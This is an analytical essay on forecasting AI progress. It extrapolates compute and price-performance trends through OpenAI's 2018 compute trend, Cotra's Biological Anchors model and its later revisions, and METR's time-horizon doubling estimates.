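A forecaster can extrapolate a growth rate that depends on one-time gains only while enough of those gains remain. Shorter number formats, matrix units and skipping zeros added about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year to the fixed-format rate of 0.13. If these sources have one order of magnitude left, they can keep adding this much for about six years, after which only the fixed-format rate remains.

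Subtracting the remaining room from the gap is simpler for a distant goal, as in the earlier calculation with an expected jump. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude.

| Assumption about unrepeatable gains | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| They continue forever at the past pace | 13 years |
| A factor of 10 is left | 22 years |
| A factor of 2 is left | 28 years |
| Nothing is left | 30 years |

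If the remaining one-time gains amount to a factor of ten rather than a factor of two, the wait is six years shorter. Assuming that the gains never end shortens it by at least nine more years. For a goal only one order of magnitude away, the headline rate is defensible if a factor of ten is left, because the gains would not run out before the forecast ends.

These figures also assume that the fixed-format rate continues, although it depends on better transistors and on larger, more power-hungry chips. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's remark that the company's engineers have to invent and test new ingredients for every processor. A trend that needs a new invention each time can stop without warning in the past data.

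The most direct sign that this run of one-time gains is ending would be a new chip whose headline speed rises no faster than its speed in the old number format. Another would be developers declining to use the shorter formats that chips offer. A third would be more of each gain coming from extra silicon and power, and the B200 already points in this direction. It is five times as fast as the H100, but a factor of two comes from 4-bit numbers and another factor of two from using two of the largest pieces of silicon that factories can make, which leaves only a factor of 1.25 for everything else.

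Data on memory and links suggest the opposite. Epoch AI now rates chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold. Much of both increases came from buying more chips, but the difference between them came from a shift towards hardware that moves data better. If number formats stop shrinking and that difference persists, the one-time gains will be coming from memory and communication instead, and forecasters will need a new estimate of how much further those can improve.

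## OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" trend: extrapolating a fast period

Developers can train an AI model with more compute by using faster chips, buying more chips, or running them for longer. After 2012 the leading developers did all three, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster than chip performance. OpenAI measured this growth in 2018 and argued that it could well continue. Because OpenAI published its figures, we can compare the trend with later training runs.

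### Fifteen training runs

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plots 15 results from 2012 to late 2017. The earliest is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the move to GPUs, and the latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute, so the chart tracks the largest projects rather than typical research. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, used about a twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

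OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. When a paper described its network in detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example, tripled that to include the calculations that adjust the parameters, and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058.

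OpenAI aimed for estimates that were correct within a factor of two or three, but some required rougher guesses. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI multiplied its result by about 32, because the production version had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times. Even a 32-fold error would be small compared with the 300,000-fold growth between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

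On the best-fitting line, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing by a factor of 11.5 a year, or 1.06 orders of magnitude. OpenAI originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as recorded in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Measured in orders of magnitude a year, the recent rate on the chart was therefore seven times the long-run rate.

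OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected five more years of such growth with existing kinds of hardware.

### Chips, parallelism and money

OpenAI attributed part of the growth to specialised chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most results came from one to eight GPUs. For the next two years large projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Methods that became common around 2016 raised this limit. Researchers processed many more examples before each update to the network, trained thousands of candidate networks side by side, or had a program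 play huge numbers of games against itself. TPUs and faster links between chips also helped.

OpenAI's worked examples allow a rough estimate of how much of the growth in compute came from faster hardware. Xception, a Google image-recognition network from 2016, used about 860 times as much compute as AlexNet. Google used 30 times as many GPU cards, ran them 5.5 times as long, and had cards 5.4 times as fast. Faster cards therefore supplied 0.7 of the 2.9 orders of magnitude, or about a quarter. Adjusted for price, their share was probably smaller, because AlexNet ran on gaming cards and Xception on more expensive data-centre cards.

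Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, separated spending from price-performance for the whole trend. Using the 3.5-month doubling time, he estimated that compute grew by about an order of magnitude a year. The price of compute had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but only tenfold every 12 years more recently, so price-performance was improving by 0.08 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. Spending accounted for the remaining 0.78 to 0.95, which means the cost of the largest experiment grew six- to ninefold each year.

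This split may understate hardware's contribution. The 2021 review *Transformative AI and Compute* argues that growth beyond Moore's law should not all be attributed to spending, because Moore's law leaves out changes such as the move from CPUs to GPUs. Carey avoided part of that problem by using GPU prices, but his recent price data were for 32-bit arithmetic, while OpenAI counted every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Some of the growth Carey attributed to spending may therefore have come from shorter number formats.

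Once engineers have developed a better chip design, every later project can use it, but developers must pay for each large training run separately. Their budgets can grow much faster than the economy only while they are small. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards, so spending on its successors could increase tenfold several times before the cost became significant for a large company.

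### When the money would run out

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. DeepMind's chief executive had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. The final run alone would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, and Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that.

Carey set the limit for a private company at $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. He set the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of national income, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project. He estimated that a company could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five to six. Correcting a small error in his conversion of growth rates shortens both periods by three to six months.

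Carey also considered specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper than the price trend implied. With these, the growth could continue for another three to four years, which gave him an outer limit of about ten years. A tenfold gain would therefore extend the trend by little more than a year. In the example based on Google's 2016 figures, the same gain was worth seven years to a forecaster who relied on Moore's law, because a given hardware improvement covers more years of a slower trend.

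Although the trend must end soon, it could first reach an important level of computing power. Carey calculated that simulating a human brain for 18 years, at the median published estimate of its computing power, would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ operations. On trend, training runs would reach that amount within three and a half years. A human would need about 285 years to play through AlphaGo Zero's practice games, and if AI needed that much practice, the date would be 14 months later. Both figures assume a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, so they are estimates of when computing power would stop being an obstacle, not of when human-level AI would arrive.

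### Should the news lengthen estimates?

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel thought OpenAI's finding should by default make people expect powerful AI later, although many readers took it as a reason to expect it sooner. On this reading, anyone who had underestimated the growth of compute had overestimated both how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last. Garfinkel compared AI with drug research, where people see rapidly rising spending and steady results as a bad sign.

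An example shows how the two points depend on each other. If AI advances by one unit a year entirely because of compute, a forecaster who believes that compute doubles every two years will estimate that each order of magnitude of compute adds 6.6 units of progress. If the forecaster then learns that compute actually grows by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, the estimate falls to 0.94 units. The forecast doesn't change as long as compute keeps growing at this faster rate, because the faster growth and the lower returns cancel out. But if growth later slows to a doubling every two years, progress falls to 0.14 units a year and any remaining wait becomes seven times as long. If half of the progress had come from better algorithms, and these kept improving at the same pace, the wait would become only 1.75 times as long.

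Garfinkel's reasoning matches the "expect it later" half of Babcock's argument, but concerns budgets instead of a chip. In both cases, part of the recent progress came from something that can't continue. But the first TPU had already delivered its gain when Google announced it, so a forecaster had to remove that gain from the growth rate at once. Spending could keep rising for several more years, so a goal close enough to reach before budgets ran out would not be delayed.

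Garfinkel accepted that a forecaster with an independent estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI, such as one based on the brain, might now expect compute to reach that level in five years instead of ten. He doubted that such a forecast could be convincing, because the forecaster would also have to show that compute would reach that level before growth stalled, and that little else would then be needed.

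Participants in an online discussion in March 2019 weighed the two responses. One treated AI's abilities as the product of compute and algorithms, so if compute is larger than people thought, either the algorithms are worse or the abilities are greater than they thought. Garfinkel's reading assumes that people can already judge AI's present abilities fairly well. The participant agreed that people should probably lower their estimate of the algorithms, but did not expect AI any later, because the trend seemed likely to reach the brain's level of compute before it ended. Another participant, who forecast from general impressions of research progress, said that people who did this without knowing how fast compute was growing should move their estimates later.

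### The forecast for March 2023

The growth slowed sharply almost as soon as OpenAI had described it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute for the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required a run roughly 100 times as large as GPT-3. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, so the larger run would have cost $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion. Large companies could have afforded that, but none spent it. Developers stopped far below the limits that Carey had presented as upper bounds.

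Algorithms also kept improving. OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition was halving about every 17 months. At that pace, algorithmic efficiency would have grown 3.6-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, more than physical compute did.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 560,000-fold over that period. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations, so the trend predicts 9 × 10²⁸ operations by GPT-4's release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵. The table compares the trend's prediction with other forecasts that someone could have made from the same starting point, using Carey's range for price-performance.

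| Assumption after AlphaGo Zero | Orders of magnitude per year | Compute in March 2023 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 1.06 | 9 × 10²⁸ | 4,300 times too high |
| The trend continues without better chips | 0.81 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 190 times too high |
| Budgets stay fixed, prices fall quickly | 0.25 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 times too low |
| Budgets stay fixed, prices fall slowly | 0.08 | 5 × 10²³ | 46 times too low |
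| Actual growth | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | – |

Removing the contribution of better chips would have corrected only about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, because most of the unsustainable growth came from spending. A forecast that assumed flat budgets would have been much closer than one that extended the trend, but still too low.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* classes its own figure as speculative, so the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. Even at the top of that range, GPT-4's compute would be nearly 140 times below the trend, whereas the quicker of the two fixed-budget forecasts lies inside the range. Following the trend would also have been unaffordable by then. A projection from Carey's $10 million puts the cost of the trend's 9 × 10²⁸ operations at between $250 billion and $2 trillion.

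The size of the error depends on the starting point, because AlphaGo Zero was well above the fitted line. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* describes it and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, as more than ten times larger than any earlier model. Lyzhov's figure of 100 times GPT-3 appears to start from the fitted line. Extending that figure to March 2023 gives a forecast roughly 100 to 300 times too high, rather than 4,300 times.

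The growth rate also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's list of notable models now gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times fewer than OpenAI's figure. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure covers only the adjustment of the network, while OpenAI also counted the games the program played against itself. With the lower figure, compute grew about fourfold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Some of OpenAI's fast period remains, because Google's 2016 translation system still implies elevenfold annual growth up to 2016, but the estimate for that system depends partly on a guess.

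DeepMind generated AlphaZero's games on Google's first TPUs, so an inference-only chip still raised the compute that OpenAI counted as training.

### Growth since 2020

After the pause, growth resumed at about two-thirds of the old rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so the new rate can be split in the same way as the old one.

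| Orders of magnitude per year | 2012–2017, Carey's split | Since 2020, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Price-performance | 0.08–0.25 | 0.17 (since 2023) |
| Spending | 0.78–0.95 | 0.54 |

Chips do not explain the slowdown, because their price-performance is improving at a rate in the middle of Carey's range. The fast period depended on a temporary, rapid rise in budgets as the largest projects moved from a few gaming cards to a large company's data centres. AlphaGo Zero's unusual size made growth in that period look even faster.

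Spending kept rising for longer than the sceptics had expected, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to this increase. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet. That works out at fivefold growth a year over almost 13 years, which matches the rate since 2020 because the fast years and the pause after them roughly offset each other.

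Grok 4's training compute also came close to Carey's figure for simulating a brain for 18 years. On the 2018 trend, developers would have reached this level by about the end of 2021, but they took three and a half years longer. Judging by the cost of training models of GPT-4's generation, they probably spent far less than the $20 billion Carey had assumed a private company could spend.

Scaling up GPT-3's estimated cost gives a rough check. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which would have cost $8 billion to $19 billion at 2020 prices. If price-performance improved by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year between the two models, the cost would fall to $1 billion to $3 billion.

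Garfinkel had expected AI progress to slow soon if compute was its main driver and little else changed. Compute growth did slow, but on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer step-by-step reasoning. The index doesn't measure how much of this improvement came from compute. Still, a forecaster who in 2019 pushed back their estimated arrival date because they expected compute growth to slow could have missed a later acceleration from other sources.

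Spending still limits growth in compute, though the limit has moved since 2018. OpenAI considered absolute limits far away then because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. Capital spending on AI alone is now approaching that sum, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, it rises twelvefold every two years. The leading laboratories' compute can still grow faster than the world total for a few years if they take a larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the world adds chips, and some newer forecasts already assume slower growth for this reason.

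## Biological Anchors: a forecast built on the long-run price of computing

Training budgets cannot outgrow the economy for long, so a forecast that reaches several decades ahead must rely on the price of compute. Babcock thought a jump in hardware should move this kind of long-run estimate earlier. The most detailed example is Biological Anchors, a model that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate. Two forecasters had tried to estimate that rate in late 2017, while AI was moving to more specialised chips.

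### Two forecasts from late 2017

Grace (2017) checked whether the price of computing was still falling at its usual pace, which had been tenfold about every four years over the previous couple of decades. On the best recent data she could find, a tenfold fall took about 12 years. In a long-run forecast, the slower pace triples the wait to close any given gap, and a one-time tenfold gain saves 12 years instead of four.

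Grace's data were poor. She used the theoretical speeds of GPUs listed on Wikipedia and processor test results from the company PassMark, and warned that errors could hide half an order of magnitude of progress. Computing in 2017 also mostly looked much cheaper than older trends predicted, even though its price was falling more slowly. She suspected that the old and new measures did not match, or that prices had fallen unusually fast at some point in between. If the second explanation is right, a forecaster who updated only the rate of decline would have missed that sudden drop. Google's TPU could hardly have appeared in the Wikipedia or PassMark data, because Google did not sell it.

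Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, noticed that GPU and CPU trends had diverged and wanted the trend for specialised chips. He used the experience curve, the tendency of manufacturing costs to fall as total production grows. He wanted to extrapolate TPU shipments but found too little data, so he turned to Nvidia's sales to data centres and carmakers, which suggested growth of 15% to 100% a year. He chose about 15% because shipments of ordinary processors had grown at that rate from 1995 to 2010 and he attributed much of Nvidia's recent growth to fads. He concluded that AI computing would become about ten times cheaper per decade, or 0.1 orders of magnitude a year.

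McCluskey used published estimates of the brain's computing power to estimate that human-level hardware would cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour. He expected organisations to wait until the hourly price was $100,000 to $1 million. In the worst case, the price had to fall 10,000-fold. At 12 years for each tenfold drop, that gave a rough upper bound of 2063. An unexpected tenfold gain would bring that bound forward to 2051.

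McCluskey thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in the mid to late 2030s, and this central estimate would have moved much less. At the midpoint of the range, the hardware was already roughly affordable in 2017, and he expected another 10 to 30 years of trial and error before anyone used it to build human-level AI. Cheaper compute would let developers run more trials at once, but the method does not show how many years this would save.

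### The four parts of Cotra's model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. The model compares the compute needed with the effective compute that the largest training run could use:

effective compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent × gain from algorithms since 2020.

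Cotra estimated the compute needed using six biological reference points, or anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another is all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. A third uses the amount of information in the human genome to estimate the size of the model. The other three assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and differ in the length of the tasks it trains on, from seconds to years. Longer tasks need more compute per training example.

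The six anchors' estimates of the computing requirement together span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that all six were too low.

The other three parts follow trends that eventually level off. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasons for most of the values in the table.

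| Part of the model | Value in 2025 | Growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | 10²⁴ operations per dollar |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's output, growing 3% a year |
| Algorithms | – | compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 1 to 5 orders of magnitude |

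With these values, the chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI was 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median date of 2052. The system might not be built as soon as someone could afford the compute, but Cotra's own median date for its arrival was 2050.

### The allowance for specialised chips

Cotra weighed the slow growth in price-performance from 2008 to 2018 against the faster trend before it. She gave each recent year more weight, but did not want to extend one slow decade over most of a century, since the faster trend had lasted longer and continued through more than one change of hardware. Her doubling time of 2.5 years means a tenfold gain every 8.3 years, which lies between Grace's two rates.

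Cotra also listed possible sources of improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises the list, under which price-performance could rise 144-fold in about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chip designs for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from three doublings as the industry matured, because manufacturers would spread research costs over longer product lives, charge less for each chip and produce more efficiently at scale.

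Cotra called the sixfold gain from chip design "one-time" and expected it within five to ten years. A factor of 2 would come from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The remaining factor of 3 would come from reducing the cost of moving data, which she thought made up 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost.

The gains on her list amount to somewhat less than the 256-fold improvement over 20 years that her trend implies. Without the sixfold gain from specialised chips, they amount to only a 24-fold improvement, or a doubling every 4.4 years. The model's steady trend therefore already depends on a jump from specialised chips.

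### The effect of an unexpected tenfold gain

Suppose a new kind of chip makes compute ten times cheaper, the forecast did not include it, and prices then keep falling at the old rate. The date moves earlier by J/g, as in the simple model, but g now includes everything that makes a training run more affordable. The table assumes that the compute needed halves every three years, and it leaves out the gradual levelling-off of prices and algorithmic progress.

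| What is improving in the years before the goal | Orders of magnitude per year | Value of a tenfold gain | New median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance alone | 0.12 | 8.3 years | 2044 |
| Price-performance and algorithms, with spending at its limit | 0.23 | 4.3 years | 2048 |
| Price-performance, algorithms and fast-growing spending | 0.37 | 2.7 years | 2049 |

If only price-performance is improving, the chip saves as many years as cheaper hardware would have taken to deliver the same gain. If budgets are also growing and algorithms are improving, those two trends would have supplied two thirds of the gain anyway, so the chip saves much less time. The middle row fits Cotra's median best, because spending in the model reaches its limit in the early 2040s. The true shift would be somewhat larger than 4.3 years, since price-performance and algorithms also improve more slowly by then.

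Cotra, however, did expect specialised chips. If a chip delivers a tenfold gain and the forecast already included a factor of 6, the gain exceeds the forecast by only a factor of 1.7, and the median moves by about one year.

The wide range of possible compute requirements does not change the shift in the median, but it makes the shift matter less. Between 2030 and 2050, effective compute in the model grows by a little over six orders of magnitude, and the probability of affording transformative AI rises by 38 percentage points. Each order of magnitude therefore adds about six points, so an unexpected tenfold gain would raise the chance for 2050 from 46% to about 52%. If Cotra had known the requirement almost exactly, the same gain could have changed the forecast for 2048 from "no" to "yes". But her estimate is so uncertain that most of the probability falls on requirements that developers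 would either meet by 2050 without the new chip or miss even with it.

The effect after 2050 depends on whether the new chip raises the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per dollar or only reaches it sooner. If it only reaches the ceiling sooner, the forecast probability for 2100 hardly changes. If it also raises the ceiling tenfold, that probability rises by roughly six percentage points. The effect of Nvidia's chips likewise depends on whether a gain uses up the remaining room for improvement or adds to it.

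### The revision of 2022

Two years later, Cotra made a correction of almost exactly this size, raising her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, 9.5 times the old one. She had based the old figure on the V100, an Nvidia GPU near the end of its time as the leading chip, and its successor performed two to three times as many operations per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. The midpoints of these factors multiply to 9.4. Only the first factor came from a better chip, but all three raise the starting level in the same way.

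According to the table above, such a correction would shift the forecast by about four years, but Cotra's median moved by ten, from 2050 to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the earlier median were that a less capable system might already be transformative, that training on short tasks might be enough, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She also considered reasons to expect it later, including possible regulation and the very large investments needed. A market downturn had made her a little less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

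Her first two reasons lower the compute requirement, and changes to that requirement can be far larger than any jump in hardware. A year is about 30 million times as long as a second. If the compute per training example grows in proportion to the length of the task, replacing year-long tasks with one-second tasks lowers the requirement by 7.5 orders of magnitude, compared with one order of magnitude for the correction to the price of compute.

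A forecasting tournament in the same year gave a clear example of the error that Babcock attributed to long-run forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts about the future price of compute, among other things. According to one team's notes, quoted by Hadshar, most of its members took their prices from a Wikipedia table that left out Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. As a result, they predicted future prices that were higher than those already achieved. By 2023, actual price-performance was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

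Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, and its median date moved to about 2090. The superforecasters estimated a starting price-performance about five times lower than Cotra's revised figure (0.7 orders of magnitude). They also expected it to double only every 4.1 years, which lowers price-performance in 2050 by another 1.2 orders of magnitude, and they expected spending to grow much more slowly. Hadshar attributes most of the later date to these two growth rates.

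Part of the disagreement about prices came from specialised chips. The tournament question covered the price of a widely used processor, so its forecasters did not count improvements specific to machine learning, but Cotra did. Their figure of 4.1 years is close to the 4.4 years that Cotra's list gives without the sixfold gain. The superforecasters would probably have rejected the model itself, since they gave transformative AI by 2070 only a 3.75% chance, while the model gave it about 35% using their inputs.

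### Can price trends fix a date if the requirement is unknown?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't use our poor understanding of one to improve our poor understanding of the other. *Moore's Law*, a page on a fan wiki for the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his argument as "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". Cars do not move by contracting leg muscles, and nobody could have predicted the first aeroplane from the energy use of birds. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover new methods long before 2050 if the existing ones would take that long.

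This is a strong objection to any particular date, and it cannot be resolved with precise data on chips. When the compute requirement is uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude, it hardly matters whether prices halve every 2.5 years or every 2.3. The objection applies much less to the estimated effect of a new chip, because at constant growth a tenfold gain brings the date forward by J/g, whatever the requirement is. The exception is if developers already have enough compute and lack only the right idea, in which case cheaper hardware helps only by letting them test more ideas.

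Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had explained the model to general readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*. In December 2021 he replied to Yudkowsky that the method was useful for setting bounds on when transformative AI would arrive, not for finding the date. If developers could eventually afford even a very wasteful way of producing it, a more efficient way could only make it arrive sooner.

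We can test this reply using the model's own limits. Cotra's median for the most demanding anchor, which assumes that training takes as much computation as evolution did, was about 10⁴¹ operations with the algorithms of 2020, falling to 10³⁶ by 2100 as algorithms improve. By then, 1% of the largest economy's output would be about $2 trillion, which buys 2 × 10³⁶ operations at 10²⁴ operations per dollar. Developers could therefore just afford the evolution anchor by the end of the century, but not if price-performance levelled off at a tenth of that level. The upper bound depends more on hardware than the median does. Growth is so slow near the model's limits that a chip which raised the price-performance limit tenfold could bring the upper bound forward by decades.

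According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra saw the assumption of one enormous training run as a useful upper bound but also found reasons to regard it as a lower bound, so she treated it as a central estimate. That choice is hard to defend against Yudkowsky's criticism, because having reasons to expect errors in both directions does not show that the errors cancel out.

The division into four parts has held up better than the anchors. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the model, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared the model to a climate model rather than an extended graph of past temperatures. He pointed out that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use the model by entering a higher requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps investment, price-performance and algorithms as separate parts,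 but replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, the measured relations between a network's training compute and its accuracy. These relations bound the requirement without any assumption about brains.

Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, thought that the forecast came down to assuming that Moore's law would continue. At the growth rates in the table, price-performance accounts for about a third of the growth in effective compute while spending is rising quickly, and about half once spending reaches its limit. The criticism is therefore half right for a median in the 2050s, but weaker for earlier dates.

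### The model's assumptions in 2026

Cotra's 2020 values imply that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10²⁶ operations, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the forecast was close. Cotra's revised 2022 price would have made it worse, because $1 billion would have bought 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly eight times Grok 4's total. Grok 4's developer may have paid more per operation than the revised price, or spent less than $1 billion on the run.

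From 2023 to 2025, price-performance doubled about every 1.7 years on Epoch AI's measure, faster than the 2.5 years the model assumed. The difference is 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, so it would take about 19 years for price-performance to become ten times better than the model predicted.

The forecast was much further off on algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 comparison by John Crox of actual growth with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended the model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms accounted for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. They had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures it tripled each year. Underestimating algorithmic progress by that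 much is equivalent to missing a tenfold improvement in chips every 2.8 years.

Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was OpenAI's study of how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements.

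Davidson's version also lets AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that Davidson's model gives 2030 when run with Epoch AI's growth figures. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models now generally fall in the 2030s.

These newer dates still depend on an estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs, which nobody has been able to check. Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors fit the progress since 2020 and that the plausible ones lie near the average of all six, but progress so far confirms only that more effective compute produces more capable systems. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating price halving times and algorithmic progress as single fixed values, which made its range of dates too narrow. The fixed values left out the possibility of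 faster growth than expected, among others.

It also reduces how much a new chip changes the forecast. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, an unexpected tenfold gain in price-performance brings the date forward by only about one year, compared with more than four in Cotra's original model. If spending stopped growing while prices and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, the same gain would bring the date forward by a year and a half. If algorithms also stopped improving, it would do so by nearly six years.

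## Time-horizon forecasts: estimates built on recent progress

The forecasts of human-level AI that people discussed most in 2026 extend a trend in what AI systems can already do, usually METR's time horizon, rather than starting from the brain's computing power. Babcock's advice to expect AI later applies to these forecasts if part of the recent pace has a temporary cause. Time horizons have grown more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019, and compute budgets grew quickly in the same years.

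### How METR measures a time horizon

METR finds out how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person. For most tasks, it hires contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts every task six times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the chance of success at each length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

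METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any two hours of professional work. The contractors also know as little about a task's background as a new employee would, so someone familiar with the project would often finish sooner.

### Doubling times by period

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The last column of the table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025. The model's horizon was 320 minutes, and a month of work is about 167 hours, so a one-month horizon was five doublings away.

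| Data used | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 0.56 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 0.84 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.24 | February 2027 |

The choice of period changes the date by 17 months, and the choice of tasks also matters. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, by 55%.

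The measurements are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The doubling time, which matters more for a distant date, is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or eight months of progress at the slow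 pace and three and a half months at the fast one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger contractors for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

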